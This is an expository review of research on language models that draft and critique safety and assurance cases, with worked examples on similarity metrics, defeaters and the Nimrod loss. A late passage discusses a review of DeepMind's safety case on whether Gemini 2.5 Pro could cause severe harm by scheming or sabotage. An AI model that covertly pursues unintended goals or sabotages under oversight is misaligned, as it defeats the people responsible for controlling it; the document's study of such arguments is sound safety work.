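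Bloomfield and Rushby say that these input probabilities are unrealistic and that the relationships matter more than the values. The presentation *Confidence Measures* says that CLARISSA's scores are meant to help assessors keep track of weak and strong parts of an argument, not to make overall decisions. This use is much more modest than the one Graydon and Holloway criticised, but it still needs testing. They suggest a simple first trial in which several assessors apply the same technique to the same argument, to see whether their scores agree.

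## Language models that write safety arguments

AdvoCATE fills in the blanks of a pattern from a table, so engineers first have to put their facts into rows and columns. A language model can take the facts from ordinary prose, such as a system description copied from a report, which saves preparation and suits companies that have no formal design models. But the table also determines how many branches the argument has and what goes in each blank, and a language model has to infer both.

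Most published experiments used GPT-4-generation models from 2023 and 2024. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), one of the earliest, tested GPT-4 on the rules of GSN and then had it write 32 safety cases to compare with two existing ones.

### From a pattern to a diagram

Odu, Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models*, turn the pattern's diagram into short logical statements called predicates, which a model can read as text. In their format, a small invented pattern for the battery hazards would look like this:

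`Goal(G1, "Hazard {h} is mitigated")`
`Strategy(S1, "Argument over the causes of {h}")`
`Goal(G2, "Cause {c} is controlled")`
`HasPlaceholder(G1), HasPlaceholder(S1), HasPlaceholder(G2)`
`SupportedBy(G1, [S1], 1)`
`SupportedBy(S1, [G2], 2)`
`HasMultiplicity(S1, [G2], 1 of *)`

The curly brackets mark the blanks. The "SupportedBy" lines record which node supports which, and at what depth. The last line allows one or more copies of G2, so each cause can have its own goal.

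The prompt contains this pattern and a request to follow it in writing an argument for a named system. It can also include a description of the system, an explanation of GSN, and a worked example with another pattern and its finished argument. The model outputs a structured list of goals, strategies and solutions, which a program draws as a GSN tree.

*SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that does this. The user chooses GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo and supplies the pattern and the facts about the system. The tool sends the prompt to the model, turns the reply into a diagram and lets the user correct it in a drag-and-drop editor. As the user draws, the tool writes the matching text. It is meant to speed up first drafts, which people then refine.

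SmartGSN can also look for a known pattern in an existing argument. It calculates two text similarity scores between the pattern and the argument, and the language model reports a match if both scores reach a threshold the user sets. The tool found the pattern in all five test arguments at a threshold of 0.2, although one argument combined two patterns and the tool can look for only one at a time. It found a pattern in two arguments at 0.6 and in none at 0.8. The published test paired each argument only with a pattern its authors had used, so a tool that always reported a match would have done just as well.

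Further training is an alternative to long prompts. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) fine-tuned the small open model Llama-3-8B to write GSN safety cases from safety analyses and system descriptions.

### The pattern experiments

Odu and colleagues collected six patterns and five partial assurance cases that people had written from them. The systems were:

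- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones;
- BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines;
- a patient-controlled infusion pump;
- an instant messaging server;
- a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans.

Only the arguments for BlueROV2 and the pump are safety cases. Those for ACAS Xu and the messaging server are about security, and the DeepMind argument is about whether people can interpret the system's output. Each human-written argument has 23 to 27 elements.

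The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo under nine conditions, running each model five times per condition. In one condition, the models received only a request for an assurance case for the named system. The other eight all included the pattern and covered every combination of including or omitting the worked example, the explanation of GSN and the system description. The DeepMind argument served as the worked example, so these eight conditions used the other four systems and produced 320 arguments.

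The researchers then scored how closely each argument resembled the human-written one, using three measures that run from 0 to 1 in practice. "Exact match" compares the texts character by character and, despite its name, gives partial credit. BLEU, which is also used for machine translation, counts short runs of words that the two texts share. The third, which the team calls semantic similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the texts.

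The results were poor without a pattern. The median semantic similarity never exceeded 0.23, and many arguments had no clear hierarchy. GPT-4 Turbo used "S" for both strategies and solutions in one argument and invented a node type called "Inference" in another. A structural check would catch such faults.

The pattern made a large difference. The most successful condition included the pattern, the worked example and the system description but not the explanation of GSN, which may have been unnecessary because the models had already learned the notation. The table gives the median scores for this condition and the average of two team members' ratings on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

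| System | Model | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| ACAS Xu | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| BlueROV2 | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| BlueROV2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Infusion pump | GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Infusion pump | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 3.3 |
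| Messaging server | GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Messaging server | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 3.6 |

Across the eight conditions with a pattern, GPT-4o scored higher in 77 per cent of comparisons. Its arguments had an average rating of 2.75, against 3.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, both close to "moderately reasonable".

Odu and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains indispensable, and recommend that a model write the first draft and experts correct it, because a model may misread a pattern, overlook a regulatory requirement or make something up. They also say that the models save time, but they did not measure how long it takes to write an argument by hand or to correct a generated one. Correcting a draft rated 3 could take a while, since the reviewer first has to find the errors.

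The experiments also don't show whether predicates help. All eight conditions with a pattern presented it as predicates rather than plain text or a picture, so the improvement may come from the pattern itself.

### What the similarity scores measure

An invented example shows why a high score can be misleading. Suppose the human-written argument contains this claim:

- The camera detects every obstacle in time for the vehicle to stop.

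One model changes "detects" to "may detect", and another rewrites the sentence:

- The camera may detect every obstacle in time for the vehicle to stop.
- The camera always spots an obstacle early enough for the vehicle to stop.

The version with "may detect" would be true even if the camera missed half the obstacles, so it cannot support a claim that the vehicle avoids collisions. The rewritten version keeps the original meaning.

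A simple form of cosine similarity counts how often each word occurs. For each pair of sentences, it multiplies the two counts of every word, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts. "The" occurs twice in every version, contributing 4. The "may detect" version shares nine other words with the original, and the rewritten version shares six:

- "may detect": (4 + 9) / (√14 × √15) = 0.90
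- rewritten: (4 + 6) / (√14 × √15) = 0.69

The dangerous version gets the higher score. If the claim is one of 24 of similar length, changing only "detects" to "may detect" leaves the similarity of the whole argument above 0.99.

The published results show the same weakness. The pattern for BlueROV2 allows one or more copies of a certain goal, and the human-written argument has three. One argument from each model is published for the condition where the models received every kind of help. GPT-4o's argument has all three copies, while GPT-4 Turbo's has one and leaves out two branches. Yet GPT-4 Turbo had the higher median on all three measures in that condition: 0.76 against 0.65 for exact match, 0.58 against 0.54 for BLEU, and 0.89 against 0.88 for semantic similarity.

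GPT-4o probably lost points for writing too much. Its argument had 42 elements, while the human-written one had 24 and GPT-4 Turbo's had 18, partly because it developed two branches that the human authors had left unfinished. Those additions could be useful reasoning or invented support, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

Exact match also depends heavily on presentation. When the team replaced the DeepMind example with one of the other three arguments, GPT-4o's exact match for BlueROV2 fell from 0.65 to about 0.20, while semantic similarity stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. The expert ratings did not follow exact match closely either. GPT-4o's arguments had an exact match of 0.10 for the messaging server and 0.80 for BlueROV2, but the experts rated the messaging arguments slightly better.

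The NASA slides *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) call this kind of comparison a replication check because it tests whether a model can produce something like an existing human-written document. An argument that differs from the human one could be just as good, or better if the human one is flawed.

### How much of the work the prompt had already done

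The high scores for ACAS Xu are weak evidence that a model can analyse a system. The description in the prompt already listed four security requirements and three threats, linked them to each other, and included an instruction to create one goal for each threat. People had done the threat analysis, and the model had to put the results in the right places.

GPT-4o did almost as well without a description, with a semantic similarity of 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 with one. Much of the score may therefore come from copying the pattern's fixed text. The human-written argument closely resembles the pattern, and the researchers had already completed four of its nodes by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu". The published argument may also have been in the models' training data. Odu and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by presenting the patterns in their new format, but a model could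 still recognise the system's name.

The infusion pump is a better test, because GPT-4o's semantic similarity was 0.27 to 0.37 without the description and 0.73 to 0.81 with it. The model evidently used the facts in the description. This is an advantage over copying and pasting by hand, but the argument still depends on whether those facts are right.

One entry in the ACAS Xu description is questionable. It derives the threat "elevation of privileges", in which an attacker gains more access than allowed, from a requirement about unauthorised disclosure of the drone's plans. STRIDE, the Microsoft threat method it uses, has a separate category for disclosure. The choice may be deliberate, since an attacker with more access could read the plans. If it is a mistake, a model would score higher by repeating it than by correcting it.

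### Arguments about learned components

The SmartGSN paper identifies the DeepMind system as the only one of the five with learned components. The system uses one neural network to map the tissue in an eye scan and another to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Its argument was the worked example, so the scores in the table above don't measure performance on systems with learned components.

The team tested the DeepMind argument when it swapped the examples around. Semantic similarity was between 0.52 and 0.61, the lowest range of the five systems, and exact match was between 0.23 and 0.35. The learned components may not be the reason for the low scores, because the DeepMind pattern also has the most blanks, 26. Experts did not rate these arguments.

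Odu, Belle and Wang chose a more relevant system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. Apollo is open-source software for self-driving cars, and one of its components uses several learned models to predict where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. The researchers first wrote a safety case by hand with a shortened version of AMLAS. They then gave GPT-4o the patterns and supporting documents and had it re-create the argument. They conclude that combining human expertise with a language model is promising.

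The human-written argument has 38 elements but covers only the AMLAS stages on scoping, requirements and deployment. It leaves out the stages on data, learning and verification, which deal most directly with whether a learned component works. The researchers also assume that nobody has found erroneous behaviour in the component. These choices are reasonable for an example built from public information, but they mean GPT-4o did not have to argue about the hardest questions.

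The reference argument also requires the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to be no more than 0.001 metres. No prediction of where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds could be accurate to a millimetre. A model should therefore question this figure, but repeating it would bring GPT-4o's output closer to the reference.

### Telling machine-written arguments from human ones

If generated arguments have typical weaknesses, an assessor might want to know which arguments a machine wrote. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained graph neural networks to distinguish machine-written arguments from human-written ones. These networks learn from the text in each node and from the links between nodes.

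The data consisted of 46 human-written arguments and 217 machine-written ones, of which 185 came from the pattern experiments and 32 from the earlier work with GPT-4. The test set had 11 human-written and 61 machine-written arguments, and the best networks classified 70 of the 72 correctly (97 per cent). A program that always answered "machine" would have scored 85 per cent. Three general language models scored much lower, between 21 and 63 per cent.

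Ikhwantri and Marijan examined which nodes influenced one of the networks. In human-written arguments, the influence was spread over goals, claims and arguments, whereas in machine-written ones it was concentrated in high-level goals and strategies, and context nodes mattered either a lot or very little. They interpret this as a sign that language models build the upper part of an argument in a characteristic way and attach context inconsistently.

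They also matched the nodes of GPT-4o's arguments with those of the human-written ones and compared the links. In the data from the pattern experiments, only about half the links agreed. Networks trained only on machine-written arguments were much worse at predicting links in human-written arguments than networks trained on human-written ones.

However, the data contained only the text of the nodes in the machine-written arguments, so Ikhwantri and Marijan prompted GPT-4o to work out the links afterwards. They acknowledge that their networks may have learned to recognise the effects of that prompt. The number 185 also matches GPT-4o's total output across all nine conditions, so the data apparently include the 25 arguments it wrote without a pattern, many of which were badly structured.

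A bigger problem is that 39 of the 46 human-written arguments came from a single drone project, used a different tree format and had no machine-written counterparts. A network could do well by recognising the project's vocabulary or format instead of human authorship. The networks relied more on the nodes than on the links, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would use human and machine arguments about the same systems in the same notation.

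The study also reports that GPT-4o recovered most of the content of the human-written arguments, with a "node recall" of 0.75 for the pattern experiments and 0.99 for the earlier arguments. But the published formula pairs nodes without requiring them to be similar, so it mostly measures whether the machine-written argument has enough nodes. The earlier arguments were longer on average than the human ones, which would explain the 0.99. The average text similarity was only 0.04 for the earlier arguments and 0.1 for those from the pattern experiments.

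### Arguments that cite a company's own documents

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pattern experiments with the much stronger models of 2026. The scores above are for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so they are poor evidence of what a current model would do. Newer models might well handle the number of branches better, but text similarity would still be a bad way to measure this.

Researchers have recently focused more on where a model's facts come from. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a medical-device framework that grounds a model's output in evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) is a case study of generative AI for nuclear safety documents.

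*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an industrial case involving PATROLIoT, a product that monitors rural areas for wildfires, using machine learning to find smoke and flames in camera images. Its maker, the small company Catalink, has to show that the product meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, so the arguments are about security rather than how reliably the system detects fires.

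The language model works as an agent that starts with one legal requirement and a short product description. It searches the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, using what it finds to refine the next search. Once it judges that it has enough information, it writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The team ran an open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on its own computers to keep confidential documents there.

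The agent wrote 70 arguments covering seven requirements. Of their 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86 per cent) cited a source. These citations are a clear improvement over a prompt that relies on the model's memory, because a reviewer can check the cited document. The other 49 nodes could point to gaps in the company's documentation, as the team suggests, or the search may have missed existing documents.

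However, the report of a failed test could appear under a claim about encryption and still count towards the 86 per cent. Ikhwantri and colleagues say their measure covers traceability, not the correctness of the evidence.

They therefore trained a smaller language model, BERT, to classify whether one statement supports another. The training examples paired evidence from the generated arguments either with its own claim, labeled as support, or with an unrelated claim, labeled as no support. This trains the model to identify evidence about the wrong subject, but gives it little training on evidence that is about the right subject but too weak, such as "may detect" offered as support for "detects".

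On records from an independent auditor, one version of BERT judged 21 of only 24 pairs correctly, or 88 per cent. Catalink's product owner, who is also one of the paper's authors, then reviewed a sample of that version's judgements and agreed that only 42 per cent were technically correct, apparently five out of 12. The owner answered "no" or "unsure" for the rest. Both samples are tiny, but a company that used BERT to remove weak evidence automatically could easily remove good evidence or keep bad evidence.

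## Language models that look for faults

A language model's mistakes can end up in the finished safety case if it writes the argument, but they mostly just waste some of a reviewer's time if it only suggests reasons to doubt an argument that people have written. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes the first problem as false confidence and the second as false doubt. In its example, an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, citing infrared sensors the car does not have. An engineer who believes this may approve a dangerous car. If the model had instead questioned whether the infrared sensors were reliable, the engineer would have found that there were none and deleted the doubt.

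Engineers could use help finding defeaters. Eliminative argumentation is a notation that adds defeaters to the diagram as separate nodes, which engineers then try to rule out. But *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that such methods do not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant defeater. They may have blind spots, or look mainly for evidence that their system is safe.

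False doubt can do harm by leading engineers to add a safeguard they do not need, since safeguards have faults of their own. SMIRK's anomaly filter, for example, made the system miss more pedestrians. A long list of resolved doubts can also create false confidence if engineers take its length as a sign that the search was complete.

### The Large Hadron Collider and a drone's battery

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) ran the first experiment on how well a language model finds defeaters. They used GPT-3.5 and two arguments for which people had already listed defeaters. One argument, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, concerns the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage by its own particle beams. The other is a fragment, with six claims and 20 defeaters, about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission.

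The researchers prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters for a claim. They gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system. Two of them then separately compared the model's suggestions with the human list and classed each human defeater as a complete match, a partial match or no match. If one chose "complete" and the other "partial", they recorded a partial match. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

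For both arguments, GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the human defeaters and partially matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15 per cent, or 17 in all. This is a good result for an old model that had so little information about the systems.

Some of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed required knowledge of the system that the prompt did not contain, but it also had trouble with defeaters that challenge an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider concerns a 10-megahertz signal, whose loss makes the protection system dump the beam. The human-written defeater is that this may be the wrong signal to monitor, because another signal of similar frequency could make the system wrongly allow the beam to continue. GPT-3.5 accepted the choice of signal and looked for problems elsewhere.

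The match rates also don't account for the time reviewers spend on poor suggestions. Gohar and Lutz counted how many of the human defeaters the model found but not how many of its suggestions were worthless, though they mention that some were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints. A model that produced 50 vague doubts per claim could match most of a human list and still waste a lot of reviewers' time. Some human defeaters are also easy to match because they are so broad, such as "Unless there are incorrect readings".

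When Gohar and Lutz repeatedly asked for more defeaters to the battery argument, GPT-3.5 produced five that they judged reasonable and had not thought of themselves:

- a failed component drains the battery;
- an emergency elsewhere forces a longer flight;
- the drone misses a waypoint and has to go back;
- attempts to recover a lost GPS signal use extra power;
- the drone has to keep dodging something, such as attacking birds.

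Birds do attack drones, so the last suggestion is plausible. But all five describe things that could go wrong in flight rather than mistakes in reasoning. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Sarah Lehman, both of NASA, ask whether searching for such defeaters adds to the ordinary safety analysis or merely repeats it. A team with a thorough hazard analysis would probably have identified several of the five already. A team without one should do the analysis, since a model that sees one claim at a time is a poor substitute.

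### What practitioners did with the suggestions

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of two industrial assurance cases, one for the collider's protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers who wrote the two cases confirmed that 25 per cent of the defeaters were reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

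Most of the other 75 per cent could be repaired, since, according to Viger, only about 5 per cent of all the defeaters were too irrelevant or incoherent to fix. About 52 per cent gave the concrete information the researchers wanted on what the flaw is, where it is in the argument and why it matters. At least 27 per cent were therefore concrete but not confirmed by the developers. A specific suggestion can still be about a problem that the engineers have already solved.

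If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 171 suggested defeaters, the work would take nearly 29 hours, or about 40 minutes for each confirmed doubt. That time would be well spent if even one of those doubts revealed a flaw that would have caused an accident. But the defeaters covered only nine fragments of the two arguments, which have 823 nodes in total, so a full search would take much longer.

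In a separate user study, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to their arguments. They found the suggestions clear, easy to review, and especially useful as a check after their own first pass. Critical Systems Labs, which took part in the research, has since built the method into its assurance case tool, Socrates.

These figures show that practitioners found many of the doubts worth recording, but not how often a doubt led someone to change the design, run a new test or weaken a claim. The practitioners might have done as well with a simpler aid. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models learn common patterns of defeaters, people could use a checklist of those patterns instead. They also note that nobody knows how well people supervise a model's output.

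Viger's group also uses language models to find the parts of an argument that a design change affects. Unlike Resolute and similar tools, this method does not need formal links between the argument and the design. In early tests, the models did well on tightly limited changes, such as replacing every copy of one argument pattern with another. But if the model overlooks an affected claim, that claim stays in the safety case even though it is no longer true.

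### Grading the suggestions automatically

Software that discarded the weak suggestions would save reviewers much of this work. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) tried to build such software in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, using Viger and colleagues' data. Two people had rated the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as 0 (missing or unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

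One defeater was that the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system is a black box, so engineers may be unable to predict its failures. It scored 1 for "what" because the uncertainty was vague, 0 for "where" because it didn't refer to a particular claim, and 2 for "why".

The two people often disagreed. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, they gave the same rating in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 per cent. Chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent, because both gave mostly 2s. Kappa is therefore

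(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The highest kappa for any part of either argument was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues used BERT to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers, then trained simple classifiers to predict the ratings for "what" and "why". Some versions also measured how closely the defeater's text resembled the claims in the argument. They trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters on which the two people agreed, and tested them on those on which the two disagreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect classifier scores 1.

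This score is much less impressive than it looks because Rohlinger and colleagues apparently counted a prediction as correct if it matched either person's rating. If one person gave a 1 and the other a 2, any prediction except 0 would be correct. The published figures imply that the simplest classifier gave every cruise-control defeater the same rating for "why". It still scored 0.88, and no other version did better, but it scored only 0.50 and 0.38 against each person's ratings separately.

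The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues considered best overall gave the top rating in 169 of 184 cases, while the two human raters gave it in 102 and 125, so it would filter out very little. They also report that the classifier agreed with each rater more than the raters agreed with each other, but the raters' agreement was bound to be low because the test set consisted of defeaters they had disagreed about. Predicting these ratings would not be enough, because Viger and colleagues' results show that developers do not always accept a concrete suggestion.

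### Test images from familiar roads

An invented example shows what should happen after a team accepts a doubt. Suppose a safety argument claims that a pedestrian detector misses at most 5 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, on any road in a city, in daylight. The team recorded 100,000 images on 40 roads, set aside 20,000 at random for testing and trained the detector on the rest. The evidence for the claim is that the detector missed 3 per cent of pedestrians in the test images.

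The training data did not include the test images, so the argument appears to meet AMLAS's requirement for separate verification data. A language model generates the defeater that the test images may come from the same roads as the training images, so the result may not hold on other roads.

Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim, for example with a report that the detector missed pedestrians. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, perhaps because someone mislabelled the images. The defeater about the roads is an undercutting one, which attacks the step from evidence to claim, because even an accurate test report can provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar roads.

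A model could suggest this from the wording of the argument alone, because the mistake is well known in machine learning. Somebody has to check the data log to find out whether the team made it. In the example, the log lists all 40 roads in both sets. Many test images were taken within a fraction of a second of a training image, so the network may have learned to recognise particular bus stops and shop fronts.

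The team retrains the network on 32 of the roads and tests it on the other eight, where it misses 9 per cent of pedestrians, so the doubt was justified. The team then records another 160 roads for training and picks 50 new ones at random from the city map for testing. It could instead have limited the claim to the original 40 roads, which might suit a shuttle bus on a fixed route, but it would still have needed test images from other days.

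On the 50 new roads, the detector misses an average of 3.5 per cent of pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between roads. The standard error is 4/√50 = 0.57 points, so the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is

3.5 + 1.68 × 0.57 ≈ 4.5 per cent

This is below 5 per cent, so the evidence now supports the claim. The number of roads matters more than the number of images. With the same average and spread from only eight roads, the upper limit would have been 6.2 per cent, however many images the team had taken on each.

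The repaired argument replaces the single test report with three claims:

- No test road appears in the training data. A comparison of location records supports this.
- The test roads are a random sample of the city's roads, recorded in daylight. The sampling record supports this.
- With 95 per cent confidence, the average miss rate is no more than 4.5 per cent. The new test report supports this.

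A program can recheck the first claim whenever the team changes the data, which turns a doubt that a language model generated once into a permanent consistency check.

The team also needs a record of the doubt, or the next engineer may undo the repair. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and arranged them under six questions. A card for the example could look like this:

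| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Test images come from the same roads as training images. A language model raised the doubt, and the data log confirmed it. |
| When? | During verification of the detector's first version |
| Who? | The safety engineer and the data engineer who checked the log |
| Why? | The network may rely on familiar backgrounds, so the test may underestimate misses elsewhere. |
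| Where? | The pedestrian detector, on all city roads in daylight |
| How? | New test on 50 unseen roads. Some roads may still exceed 5 per cent. Repeat after retraining or if the operating area grows. |

The remaining risk in the last row is real, because a detector whose miss rate averages 3.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points almost certainly misses more than 5 per cent of pedestrians on some roads. The team has to decide whether its claim should be about the average.

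Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping a record of rejected defeaters. This is especially useful with a language model, which may generate the same mistaken defeater on every run.

### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models review whole arguments using four criteria from the GSN standard. Under these criteria, a reviewer should be able to follow the links between claims and evidence, find structural errors, check that the text is clear and complete, and look for defeaters.

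Yu and colleagues turned each criterion into instructions with a fixed format for the answers, written as predicates. A review of the unfinished battery argument might contain these lines:

`Issue(G3, "Thermal runaway is acceptably mitigated")`
`Description(I1, G3, "No argument or evidence supports this goal")`
`Suggest(I1, G3, "Add a thermal test report or develop the goal further")`

There are further predicates for duplicate labels, structural errors and defeaters.

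The team used five human-written arguments, four for the models to review and one as a worked example in some prompts. Three concern cars: a lane management system, Baidu Apollo's trajectory predictor and a highly automated driving system. The others concern an infusion pump and an instant messaging server. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed the four arguments with three kinds of prompt. The first gave only the argument and the criterion, the second added the step-by-step instructions, and the third also included the example with its human review. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

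One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how well it explains the problems and possible fixes (informativeness), how free it is from invented or false statements (coherence), and how much it would help the argument's developer (usefulness). The table gives averages over the four criteria.

| Model | Informativeness, with example | Coherence, with example | Usefulness, with example | All measures, with example | All measures, plain prompt |
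|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.68 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.50 | 2.48 | 3.61 | 2.53 | 3.32 |

The detailed instructions helped every model. But the overall averages make the reviews look better than they are, because good scores for informativeness offset mediocre ones for usefulness, which matters most to a developer. One person also gave all the ratings, and there was no list of correct findings to compare the reviews with.

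With the step-by-step prompts, the reviews were most useful on structural errors, where ordinary software would do better. The infusion pump argument uses several labels twice, and AdvoCATE would report every duplicate as soon as someone saved the diagram. GPT-4.1 listed all the repeated labels in one review, but in general the models could only be relied on to find at least half of them. They also overlooked some of the undeveloped goals.

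One duplicate label caused a false finding. The pump argument has two goals labelled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the first lacks support, but Gemini reported that both do. A team could avoid such errors by running the structural checks first and giving the model an argument with unique labels.

The models did worse on the harder criteria. They often marked documents cited in the arguments as vague, although they had no access to those documents. Ikhwantri and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, dealt with a similar problem by letting the model search the company's files, and Yu and colleagues plan to try this for reviews. On defeaters, the researcher rated the reviews with an example between 3 and 3.55 for usefulness, which is moderate at best.

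DeepSeek-R1's published defeater to the Apollo argument is that two goals cite the same operational testing logs, which may not support both if they are not comprehensive enough. This gives a reviewer something to check, but the same objection could be made to almost any shared evidence. An objection to the millimetre accuracy requirement in Odu and colleagues' original version of the argument would be much more useful.

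Yu and colleagues also had the models score the arguments themselves. The models' scores for individual arguments agreed about as much as expected by chance, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15. The average scores, all between 2.5 and 3.75 on the same kind of scale, are therefore not evidence of a consensus that the arguments were mediocre. A developer should ignore a model's overall score and read the specific objections.

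Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist reviewers but that people still have to refine the results. They warn that people may rely too much on the models' reviews, and that correcting those reviews could make assurance cases more expensive. The models in all these experiments are now several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer false statements and miss fewer labels. These experiments could not have shown whether current models would find deeper faults.

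### Faults that nobody listed

CoDefeater's match rates measure how often a model finds defeaters that people have already found. A model could match all of them and still miss a fault that later causes an accident, because people may have missed it too. A model's most important suggestion might also be one that people did not list.

The user study with practitioners allows a rough estimate of how many defeaters both people and the model missed. Viger reports that only people found about 23 per cent of the defeaters and only the model found about 30 per cent. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, both found the remaining 47 per cent. Out of every 100 found, people therefore found 70 and the model found 77, including 47 of the people's 70, or 67 per cent. If the model also found 67 per cent of all the defeaters that exist, there are about 115, and people and the model both missed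 about 15.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here because models learn from what people have written and so are likely to overlook many of the same things. The true number of missed defeaters is therefore probably higher than the estimate. The calculation also does not measure how serious the missed defeaters are.

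A more direct test would be to plant known faults in an argument and count how many a model finds. This would work well for wrong numbers and missing branches. Realistic false assumptions would be harder to plant, since the person planting them has to think of them first.

A recent human review shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The safety case already included some possible defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it and found substantial new concerns.

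One of the reviewers' concerns was the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind used to argue that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update passed through the company's normal controls without any stealth, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

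Their other historical example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of faulty software, but the reviewers had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, whereas its safety case is about deliberate sabotage. The reviewers' point still applies, because someone with the same access could have made a similar change on purpose.

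If researchers had scored a language model against DeepMind's own list of defeaters, the model would have received no credit for raising the CrowdStrike outage. A current model might well produce the example in seconds, but the reviewers would still have had to decide whether an accident at one company is a fair objection to a claim about sabotage at another.

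## The Nimrod safety case and studies of quality

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode, and all 14 people on board died. As Haddon-Cave (2013) explains in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case in which they concluded that the Nimrod was safe.

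Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for two years, and the government published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. People wrote and reviewed the actual Nimrod safety case, so it gives some idea of the human performance that automation has to improve on.

### How the safety case passed

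Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each of them did.

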